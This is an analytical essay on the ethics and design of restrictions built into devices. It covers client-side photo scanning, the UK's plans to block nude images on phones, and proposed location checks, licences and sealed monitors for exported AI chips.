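A phone maker holds its signing key on different terms, which it wrote itself, and the phone's owner usually can't get the key however much notice they give. On Pettit's view, owners have reason to object to this even if the company never misuses the key. They have much less reason to object to a scanner whose banknote detector nobody can alter. That detector still blocks the teacher's poster, but it gives nobody continuing power over the teacher. Permanently fixing every restriction wouldn't work, though, because makers need updates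 to repair security flaws and correct false blocks.

Governments can dominate people too. Pettit thinks a state avoids this if its citizens share control over its laws and can contest them. A narrow statute might reduce domination by replacing a company's discretion with a rule that voters can change. A secret order increases it. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the UK government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. The law forbids companies to reveal such orders, so users could hardly have contested this one without the leak.

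Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, think that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use barely reduces freedom. Their view and Pettit's both support checks on whoever holds the keys, but they differ about a maker with a long record of good behaviour. Carter and Kramer would treat the record as good evidence that owners are free, while Pettit would say that owners still depend on the company's goodwill. It seems reasonable to treat domination as a strong reason to demand safeguards, but not as enough to reject every device that someone else can update.

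### How a sensor attracts other uses

Function creep is one way in which unused power comes into use. Rich gives three reasons to expect it from built-in restrictions.

A device that separates criminal from lawful conduct often collects information about conduct that is close to criminal. For instance, a filter that blocks websites with child sexual abuse images could also detect when someone visits a lawful pornography site. A record that someone tried to commit a crime can ruin their reputation, even if the record is wrong.

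Data that reveals little on its own can reveal a lot when combined with other records. Rich expects data brokers and government intelligence centres to want the data these devices collect, because they often can't get it elsewhere.

Other technology can also "piggyback" on the restriction. A speed limiter has to measure the car's speed, but a manufacturer could put a GPS tracker in the same device. Rich thinks the pressure to add such features is certain to be intense, and that protecting privacy would require both strict limits on data collection and effective enforcement. If a law required bars on every window, the bars would collect no information, because they don't distinguish burglars from anyone else.

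The internet provider BT built a system called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block web pages containing child abuse images. In 2011, film studios asked the High Court in London to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people download pirated films. The court ordered BT to use the Cleanfeed technology, partly because BT was already using it for a different purpose and did not suggest that the cost would be excessive.

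This was not clearly an abuse, since the court acted in public and the studios had legal rights to protect. But customers who accepted a filter against child abuse had not agreed to one against piracy. The case also shows a weakness in the proportionality test. Once a restriction exists, extending it to another use costs little, so the extension is easier to justify than a new restriction for that use would have been.

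Records can be put to new uses as easily as blocks can. Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its Covid-19 contact-tracing system only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it confirmed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament later limited police use to serious offences, but by then people had already joined the system relying on the assurance.

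### Apple's plan to scan photos

These concerns are especially serious when a restriction inspects images on a phone, because phones hold more private information than almost any other device. Apple proposed such a restriction in August 2021. Its software would check photos on an iPhone just before the owner uploaded them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service.

The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo, a number designed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the image. It would compare this number with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images. Cryptography would hide the result from both the phone's owner and Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies. If they confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing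 house for such reports.

Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, three of 100 million innocent photos matched the list, but to be cautious it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average. If errors were independent, the number of false matches would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 1.4 × 10⁻³³. But errors may not be independent, because people take many nearly identical photos of the same scene.

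The calculation also covers only accidental matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted a version of the fingerprinting program from existing iPhones and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. An attacker might use this method to send someone harmless pictures that their phone would count as matches. Apple replied that the extracted program was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

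More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Apple had promised to refuse any government's demand to add other kinds of image to the list, but this was only a promise. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety campaign group, Apple wrote that such scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance.

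Apple kept a different feature from the same announcement. It blurs nude images in the Messages app on children's accounts and warns the child, without reporting anything to Apple. The original design would also have notified parents if a child under 13 viewed or sent such an image. Apple removed the notification before release, after critics warned that it could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents.

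### The argument of "Bugs in Our Pockets"

In October 2021, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security researchers published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, the most detailed case against plans like Apple's. They call the technique client-side scanning because it runs on the user's device (the "client"), not on a company's servers.

Encryption exists to keep a message's content from everyone except the sender and the recipient. A scanner that reports what it finds defeats this purpose before the message leaves the device. Supporters of scanning say that it leaves encryption intact, which Abelson and colleagues accept only in the sense that the message still travels in encrypted form. Scanning can also reach further than a wiretap, because the device holds files that its owner never meant to send to anyone.

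The scanner might not have stayed within its original limits. Apple intended it to check only photos on their way to iCloud, and only against known abuse images. Both limits were policy choices, and similar software could check other files for other content. Users could not easily detect a change to the list of fingerprints, because they can't tell what picture a fingerprint represents.

Scanning also gives attackers more targets. Users would have to trust the people who write the scanner, compile the list and handle the reports, and a criminal or hostile state could attack any of them. An offender has the scanner on their own phone and can alter an image until it passes. Abelson and colleagues conclude that client-side scanning creates serious risks for everyone, while its help to the police is doubtful.

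Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disagreed in a 2022 paper. They saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and suggested that several independent child-protection organisations could vouch for the contents of a list. This would reduce the risk that one government secretly adds political images, but it gives less protection against a government that openly changes the law.

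The objections are strongest against a scanner that reports people. A block that never sends anything off the device can't start an investigation or reveal to a government who holds a banned leaflet. In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner went further, arguing that a machine sifting through data doesn't in itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. Pettit's idea suggests the reply that even if no person sees the images today, the phone already has software that inspects all of them, and whoever controls its updates could add a reporting function.

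### The UK's plans for phones

The British government adopted a broader aim in December 2025, when its plan on violence against women and girls promised to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. This requires a different kind of detector from Apple's, because a picture that a child has just taken is not on any list of known images. The phone needs a machine-learning program that recognises nudity.

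A separate proposal in Parliament would have covered adults' devices as well. During the House of Lords' work on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, the Conservative peer Lord Nash proposed that phones and tablets supplied in the UK should have "tamper-proof system software" that was highly effective at preventing people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material. The proposal did not become law. Products are rarely strictly tamper-proof, and a phone that came close would probably have to run only operating systems its maker had approved, which would restrict owners far more than the block itself.

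On 8 June 2026, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK's Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026), the demand covered existing phones and tablets as well as new ones, and adults who wanted to take or view nude images would have to verify their age. The government threatened legislation that could bring fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for technology executives. Applying the rule to existing phones means changing devices that people have already bought, which raises the same problems for owners as other updates made after purchase.

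The government found the companies' response inadequate, although the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons on 8 September that they had made "significant commitments" (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). These included progress towards blocking nude images on children's devices instead of blurring them. Apple had also introduced age checks in its operating system and tightened its protections in iMessage and FaceTime. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) describes Apple's tools as already robust and due to expand with its next operating system, iOS 27. But neither Apple's nor Google's system blocked nude images across the whole device, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026).

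Nandy therefore promised a law, without giving a date, and said that the government would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first. The next day, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) set out three principles for it:

- Phones must block nude images for everyone under 18 in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps.
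- The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- The only way past it must be for an adult to prove their age through a "robust" process.

The government appears not to have introduced a bill by early December, but politicians were again discussing whether to cover adults' phones. In November, the Labour MP Jess Phillips, a former safeguarding minister, called for every device sold in Britain to block child sexual abuse images, including live streams, according to News Made Clear's *Jess Phillips calls for devices to block child sexual abuse images* (2026). On 1 December, Lynch reported in *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (2026) that Nandy had confirmed the government was considering such a requirement. Supporters reportedly included about 50 Labour MPs.

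These proposals differ in ways that the phrase "scanning phones" obscures.

| | Apple's 2021 plan | UK plan for under-18s | Block on all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Users of iCloud Photos | Everyone until they prove they are adults | Everyone |
| Trigger | Known abuse images | Nudity, including in new images | Abuse images, including new ones and live video |
| Result | Review by Apple and a possible report after about 30 matches | The phone blocks the image | The phone blocks the image, and supporters say it need not report anything |
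| Way past it | Not using iCloud Photos | Proof of age | None for an image that the detector classifies as abuse |

### The case for blocking and the privacy objections

Supporters argue that a block on the phone can prevent abuse that nobody else can stop. Abusers often persuade or blackmail a child into making a sexual image, then use it to demand more. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, said that 91% of the reports it dealt with in 2024 contained images that children had made themselves, a category that includes images made under pressure. Its service for children who want an image removed received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025.

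In October, 106 MPs wrote to Apple and Google urging them to act before the law required it. They argued that online child sexual abuse takes place out of sight of moderators, partly on private messaging services that the UK's planned social media ban for under-16s would not cover. *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026), by the child-protection charity NSPCC, estimates that police would have recorded 11,400 online child sexual abuse offences since the June ultimatum, or about 100 a day.

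These figures show that the block has a serious aim, but not how much abuse it would prevent. They are also hard to reconcile. Nandy told Parliament that around 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year have an online element, while the NSPCC's rate would amount to about 36,500 a year, presumably because the two count different offences. To estimate the benefit, the government would need to know how many cases begin with an image that a child takes or sends on a phone the block would cover, and how many abusers would find another way. A child's phone is at least a promising place for a block. Most children aren't determined to defeat it, though an abuser might coach them. A delay may also give a frightened child time to ask for help.

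The privacy group Big Brother Watch opposes the plan to cover every device. Its head of advocacy, Jack Coulson, warns that the software would censor innocent family photos, that technology companies might use private images to train AI models, and that governments could later repurpose the system for wider surveillance (Big Brother Watch, *BBC*, 2026). He prefers targeted policing and tougher enforcement, and notes that eight in ten people convicted of possessing abuse images avoid prison.

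The warning about family photos applies more strongly to this plan than to the one for children. On a child's account, the phone only has to detect nudity, because the account already indicates the user's age. On an adult's phone, it would have to detect both that the picture shows a child and that it is abusive. It could easily mistake a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath for abuse. Matching pictures against known abuse images would avoid most such mistakes, but it would miss new images and live streams, which Phillips particularly wants to stop.

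Coulson also objects that the software would do nothing to bring abusers to justice. That is true if it sends no reports, but sending none is what makes it less intrusive. John Tanagho of International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation, argues that blocking tools can work without sending reports or weakening encryption, and admits that they wouldn't stop everything. A government has to choose between blocking some images privately and monitoring everyone to gather evidence. If it claims both benefits, it is proposing a reporting scanner, and the arguments of Abelson and colleagues apply in full.

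### Restricting children by checking adults

The objection to paternalism is much weaker when the users are children. In the UK, it is also generally illegal for anyone, including the child pictured, to take or share a nude image of someone under 18. Blocking children from taking and sending such images of themselves therefore prevents little lawful activity.

Blocking what children view could stop much more. A nudity detector might block a Renaissance painting, a diagram in a sex education lesson or a leaflet about breast cancer. The principles make no exception for medicine, so a 17-year-old might be unable to send a doctor a photo of a rash. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to privacy and information and requires adults to take account of their developing abilities, but a single rule for everyone under 18 sets the same limits for a six-year-old and a 17-year-old.

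Parents would have no say either, since only an adult user can remove the block. This protects children whose parents are careless or abusive, but it prevents a responsible parent from allowing an older teenager to use an art or health app that the filter blocks. An exception for approved medical and educational apps would help without letting every parent turn off the block.

A restriction on children also affects adults, because a phone can't exempt adults until it has evidence of who they are. Under the UK plan, the phone would treat every user as a child until they proved otherwise. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister after Starmer, said companies would have to prove that a user is an adult. In practice, the adult would have to supply the proof, perhaps a passport, a bank record or a face scan. Some people have no suitable document, and others reasonably don't want to give one to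 a company. Adults who don't supply proof would lose the lawful use of their own cameras for intimate pictures.

Age checks also create records that can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers who breached one of its suppliers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent the photos to prove their age. A request to unlock nudity would be especially sensitive because it reveals more than the user's age. A better design would check once that a user is over 18, store only a yes or no on the phone, and use that answer for every age-restricted function. Nobody could then infer from the check which function the user wanted.

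Even that design would make some mistakes. A child may inherit a parent's phone with the adult setting still on, and an abuser can give a child a phone that an adult has already verified. Regular rechecks would catch more of these cases, but adults would have to keep proving their age. The government should count this burden on tens of millions of adults as a drawback of the restriction, even though the law would describe it as applying only to children.

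### Safeguards on control

Several safeguards can limit what makers and governments do with a restriction. Each prevents a particular abuse, and some work only in combination.

A ban on sending reports off the device prevents a false block from turning into an accusation. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and his phone automatically saved the pictures to Google's cloud storage. Google's software flagged them as abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022. If the phone had only blocked the picture, the family would have had trouble reaching the doctor but would not have faced an investigation. The ban also has to cover crash reports, usage statistics and samples collected to improve the detector, since these can carry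 the same information off the device. A later update could remove the ban.

Published rules make it harder to widen a restriction in secret, and they let users and legislators object to changes. They are less informative when the restriction relies on machine learning, because a law may use the word "nude", but the phone will block any image that scores above a threshold chosen by Apple or Google. The companies should therefore publish the threshold, the error rates for different kinds of image, and a dated notice of every change. But nobody can publish a list of abuse images, and a secret government order could override any promise of openness that the law doesn't protect.

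Open designs let outsiders check that the software does only what its maker claims, if they can also confirm that the program on the phone matches the published code, for example by building it themselves and comparing the results. Even then, access to a neural network's code does not explain why it rejected a particular picture. Openness also makes evasion easier, because offenders can study the detector. But researchers extracted Apple's fingerprinting program within days although Apple had not published the code, so secrecy may not delay skilled offenders for long.

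Splitting control among several parties prevents any one of them from changing the rules alone. Apple planned to use only image fingerprints that appeared on the lists of at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and to publish a value that users could check to confirm that their phone had the same list as everyone else's. The published value would have exposed a special list for one dissident, but not a political image that both organisations had agreed to add. Split control also fails if one government can pressure all the parties, or if the maker can replace the software that checks for their approval. It can delay urgent repairs too. Split control is also important in proposals for AI chips, where rival governments may be among the parties.

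An appeal lets someone correct a false block, as with 3D printers, but appealing a blocked intimate image may require a stranger to look at a picture the user wanted to keep private. If the picture shows a child, sending it for review could itself be illegal. Users could instead appeal the blocking of a type of image, such as medical photos, which the company can test with pictures from consenting adults. People also need to know that a block has occurred. In 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation put a Wikipedia page with a controversial album cover on its blocking list, and some internet providers showed only an error message. The foundation reversed its decision within days, but Wikipedia had many expert users who could work out what had happened and complain.

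An expiry date forces a legislature to decide again whether it wants the restriction. This helps against function creep only if the vote is a real review. A section of the US Patriot Act of 2001 that widened access to business records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing it, and it did not lapse until 2020. A restriction built into devices can also outlast the law that required it. Phones that no longer receive updates would go on blocking images unless their software was designed to stop on the law's expiry date.

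Independent review prevents the company or ministry that runs a restriction from being the only judge of whether it works. Reviewers should measure false blocks, effects on abuse and any new uses of the data. They can't do this if the company decides what they see, and if they can only make recommendations, their findings may change nothing. Abuse images are especially hard to review because few people may lawfully examine them. The organisations with permission are often the ones that compile the lists, so a reviewer may need separate legal authority.

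The ban on reporting matters most for privacy, but users can rely on it only if outsiders can inspect the software and no single party can secretly replace it. A government that wants a block without surveillance could put all three conditions in the statute and require a new act of parliament to extend the block to any other kind of content. The three principles that the UK government published in September include none of these safeguards, but the bill still could include them.

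## The test applied to AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Companies install these processors by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Sellers may need a licence from the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but nothing inside a chip stops it from working after someone smuggles it into China. Researchers and legislators have proposed three kinds of built-in mechanism to address this: a check on the chip's location, an operating licence that expires, and a sealed processor that inspects the chip's work.

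The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out an early version of this programme in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It argued that commercial chips already had much of the necessary machinery, such as secure boot, but that designers would have to harden it. How much hardening a chip needs depends on the attacker, since a design that restrains a cloud company may do nothing against a state. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale that runs from owners who spend little on an attack and fear discovery, through owners who spend heavily but in secret, to governments that spend heavily and don't mind being discovered.

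### Estimating location from signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. It converts the time into a distance. Several landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where their circles overlap.

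Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled out and back, so each leg took at most 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which lowers the practical limit to about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter still, because detours and the chip's own processing take up some of the time.

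If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan, the Chinese island province nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, could rule out China only if the reply came within about a millisecond. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

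An owner can easily slow a reply down, which makes the chip look further away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the chip is somewhere prohibited, although that would be hard on an honest owner with a congested connection. Speeding a reply up is more useful to a smuggler, because it makes the chip seem closer than it is. A rented private fibre line may do this by beating the delays that the server allows for in ordinary internet traffic. No line can beat the 1,500 km limit, however, so a server that relies only on the speed of light is harder to fool but rules out fewer places. A smuggler could also hack a landmark, or copy the chip's private key to another chip in a permitted country.

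The method can't find a chip that is switched off, in a crate, or in a data centre disconnected from the internet. Some AI developers want to disconnect their data centres for security. A regulator therefore has to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't respond.

This is the most developed of the three designs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own version. It estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is a tiny fraction of a large chipmaker's profits.

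### An operating licence that runs out

O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which a licence provider, which might be a regulator, signs a short file specifying one chip, a licence serial number and an amount of work. The chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that the owner can't alter. It rejects licences for other chips and licences whose serial numbers it has already used. A meter then counts the work, for instance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

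Because a single meter would give an attacker only one circuit to defeat, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each performing an essential function such as routing data. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. Its allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops performing its function. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without breaking the logic beside them. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100.

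The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware that a thief has hidden and disconnected. But honest owners' chips also stop if the provider's network fails and their licences expire. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning to deliver them by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. A power cut resets every allowance to zero, so a data centre would need fresh licences before it could restart. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently useless, and a thief who stole the keys could license any number of chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in scattered locations and requiring several parties to sign together.

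Petrie also recommends fixing the provider's public key in the chip's circuitry, so that nobody can change it later. That makes the lock stronger, but before the factory makes the chip, governments would have to decide who holds the matching private key.

Nobody appears to have built Petrie's design yet. O'Gara and colleagues say that research on AI chip licensing is at an early stage, and that mechanisms requiring large changes to a chip could take several years to reach production.

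### A sealed processor that checks agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof case. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this "guarantee processor" would monitor every instruction and every transfer of data to and from the chip. It would check these against a set of rules and block work that broke them. Several parties, such as rival governments, would have to agree on the rules and any later changes.

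For example, two countries might agree to require an outside safety test before anyone trains a model with more than a certain number of operations. Thousands of chips share the work of training, so their guarantee processors would have to add up the operations for each model without counting any twice. They would stop the training if the total went above the limit.

A rule about a model's size is fairly easy to check because it requires only a count. But a count doesn't measure purpose, so a very large weather-forecasting model would reach the limit just as a dangerous model would. A rule about purpose would require the processor to interpret what it is computing, and this requirement makes use restrictions hard to build on any general-purpose computer.

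The enclosure is another difficulty. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that the enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure would also keep out the owner's repair staff. If sensors detect a break-in, the device might blow internal fuses or physically destroy the chip, so a false alarm could be expensive.

False alarms that are rare on any one chip would be frequent in a large cluster. If each chip had one every ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Each could interrupt a training run that depends on all the chips working together.

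*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness and no functional prototypes. The H100 already counts its operations, memory traffic and power use, and designers could build on these counters. The counters would need much better protection if an owner could gain by falsifying them.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The case for acting soon rests on the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but these give only a minimum for the total, which would be two or ten times as large depending on whether they found half of the smuggling or a tenth.

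On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million also reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The Chip Security Act would create a legal duty to keep track of exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Department of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the exported chips the bill covers. The mechanism can be a signal-delay check or a periodic audit of the building where the chips are supposed to be. Rehman objects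 that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The bill is therefore weaker than its critics and some of its supporters suggest, and it doesn't require an off-switch.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Both accounts can be true, since a company may be able to build a system that nobody has yet tested on a million chips.

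Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location reveals little about its use. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or a firm with ties to China. This is a real limit, because someone who rents computing power over the internet never has to smuggle anything. The check still has some value, since a chip found in the wrong country is evidence of a crime.

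By early December the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. One of the others would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But negotiators had not yet released the final text, and in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026), an advocate of the measures put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at no more than 65%. China had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

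### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

China's distrust of American chips began to affect Nvidia before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for location tracking.

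Nvidia replied within a week, in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no such features and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a control built into every chip. He rejected the comparison with features that let owners find or erase their phones remotely, arguing that those are optional and under the user's control.

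Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this because it wanted to keep selling to China. But Reber's security argument does apply to operating licences. Petrie lists stolen keys, destroyed keys and a severed network among the dangers of an off-switch, and a successful attack could affect a whole generation of chips at once. The argument is weaker against a location check, because an attacker who broke into it would learn where the chips are but couldn't stop them.

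In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that shows customers where their chips are running. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software can track chips for US government audits. By Reber's own distinction, the software stopped being a feature under the user's control once Nvidia made it compulsory.

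### Whose rights are at stake

Companies that run data centres own most AI chips. A company has no moral character that a restriction could stunt, so objections about autonomy carry little weight for it. Its claim is about property, because it paid for hardware that it expected to use until the hardware wore out. An operating licence would make that purchase more like a lease.

A data centre's customers may lose more and have less say. A hospital that rents computing power to read scans has no contract with the licence provider, and would learn of a missed renewal when its service stopped. Customers also send the data that a guarantee processor would monitor. O'Gara and colleagues accept that badly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets or increase government surveillance.

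Foreign buyers are in the weakest political position. They can't vote for the US officials who would write the rules, and they would struggle to contest a decision to cut them off. On Pettit's account of domination, that matters even if the United States never uses its power against them. A buyer in Malaysia could refuse the chips, but few other companies sell anything comparable.

People with ordinary graphics cards have little at stake as long as the rules stay narrow. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. However, some companies have connected gaming cards to train AI models, and in 2023 the United States began to restrict exports to China of one gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090, because it was so powerful. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the 2025 bill covered chips by export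 classification. If the final version does the same without an exception for gaming cards, a gamer abroad could own a tracked card.

The measures proposed in *The Closing Window* (2026) would affect small buyers more directly. To keep chips where governments can find them, the paper recommends limiting direct sales to these buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. A university laboratory could still do its research, but it would depend on a cloud company's permission and prices.

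### Surveillance, open hardware and concentrated power

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) argues that governments can regulate AI chips without watching ordinary people. The essay defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to limit AI development together. Under it, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Either government would eventually be able to halt the chips in the other's data centres.

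The essay compares this with the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep stocks secure and submit to inspections. Most people hardly notice these rules, though doctors find them irritating and patients sometimes miss a prescription. The essay argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. It also notes that banks already check their customers' identities and that the US government imposed similar duties on some chip sales in January 2026 with little public protest.

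An H100 costs about $40,000, so anyone who owns one chose to buy it. Plan A estimates that training one leading AI model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, and no one could assemble that many in secret. The essay concedes that if production of consumer devices roughly doubled, Plan A might require a tax on them or a redesign that made them unsuitable for training AI. Plan A would also end the release of new open-weight models after 2030, which the essay calls a real loss of freedom.

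The comparison with medicines fits registration and inspections but not the off-switch. A regulator can withdraw a pharmacy's licence but can't make pills that patients already have at home stop working. The essay shows that chip rules need not involve spying on the public, but someone can still control a device without collecting information about its user.

Vipra (2024) criticises that control in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. She expects function creep, because a government able to monitor and shut down AI chips could use the same power against any computing it found inconvenient, or to favour some companies over others. Temporary licences would let a chip designer or a government decide how buyers used hardware they had paid for. She argues that this would also make it harder for new competitors to start in a market with so few companies.

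Vipra's concern about open hardware draws on the history of computing, in which people built on machines they could study and modify. A mandate for locked firmware could make an open chip design illegal to sell, since anyone could build a version without the lock. Defenders can fairly reply that the most advanced AI chips are already closed products, so a mandate would take little from their present buyers. That reply would be weaker if designs based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions software gives a processor, became fast enough to fall under the rules.

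She also doubts that on-chip controls can create trust between rivals. If the United States designs the chips, other countries can't confirm that it isn't keeping unmonitored chips for itself or building in backdoors. Such controls could push China to build its own chips sooner. The controls would then be ineffective against China, their main target, but keep their power over everyone else. The H20 dispute fits this prediction, since talk of tracking was enough to give China's regulator grounds to act against Nvidia.

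Supporters have partial answers to Vipra's argument. The Center for AI Safety, which backs the Chip Security Act, says that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, because a location check does not decrypt anything. Petrie suggests that several parties share the signing keys and that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. Keeping the data with companies limits surveillance but gives chipmakers more power. Sharing the keys limits what any one government can do, but it does not help countries that hold no share.

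### Milder ways to find missing chips

The proportionality test asks whether ordinary enforcement could achieve the same result as a hardware limit. BIS has had trouble with ordinary enforcement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained, and Avellar and Grunewald add that its technology is outdated. The government has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027. Until the agency has proper funding, nobody can be sure that ordinary enforcement would fail.

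Some milder measures affect only suspicious sales. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers would divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Exporters can also investigate who really owns a customer before selling to it. Avellar and Grunewald rate these background checks as moderately effective, but the checks can't show where a chip goes after the sale.

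Physical inspections can work, though smugglers have fooled inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used fake servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the real machines during an inspection. A signal-delay check would have been harder to fool in this way, because a fake server has no key to sign a reply.

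Avellar and Grunewald also rate random return requests highly. BIS would choose a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a place such as a US embassy. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The method needs no change to the chip, and data centres already replace failed chips. But *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rejects such mail-in inspections, and Tavenner's interview with one of its authors explains that they are not secure enough. Of the methods it examined, CSET found only physical inspections and signal-delay checks good enough.

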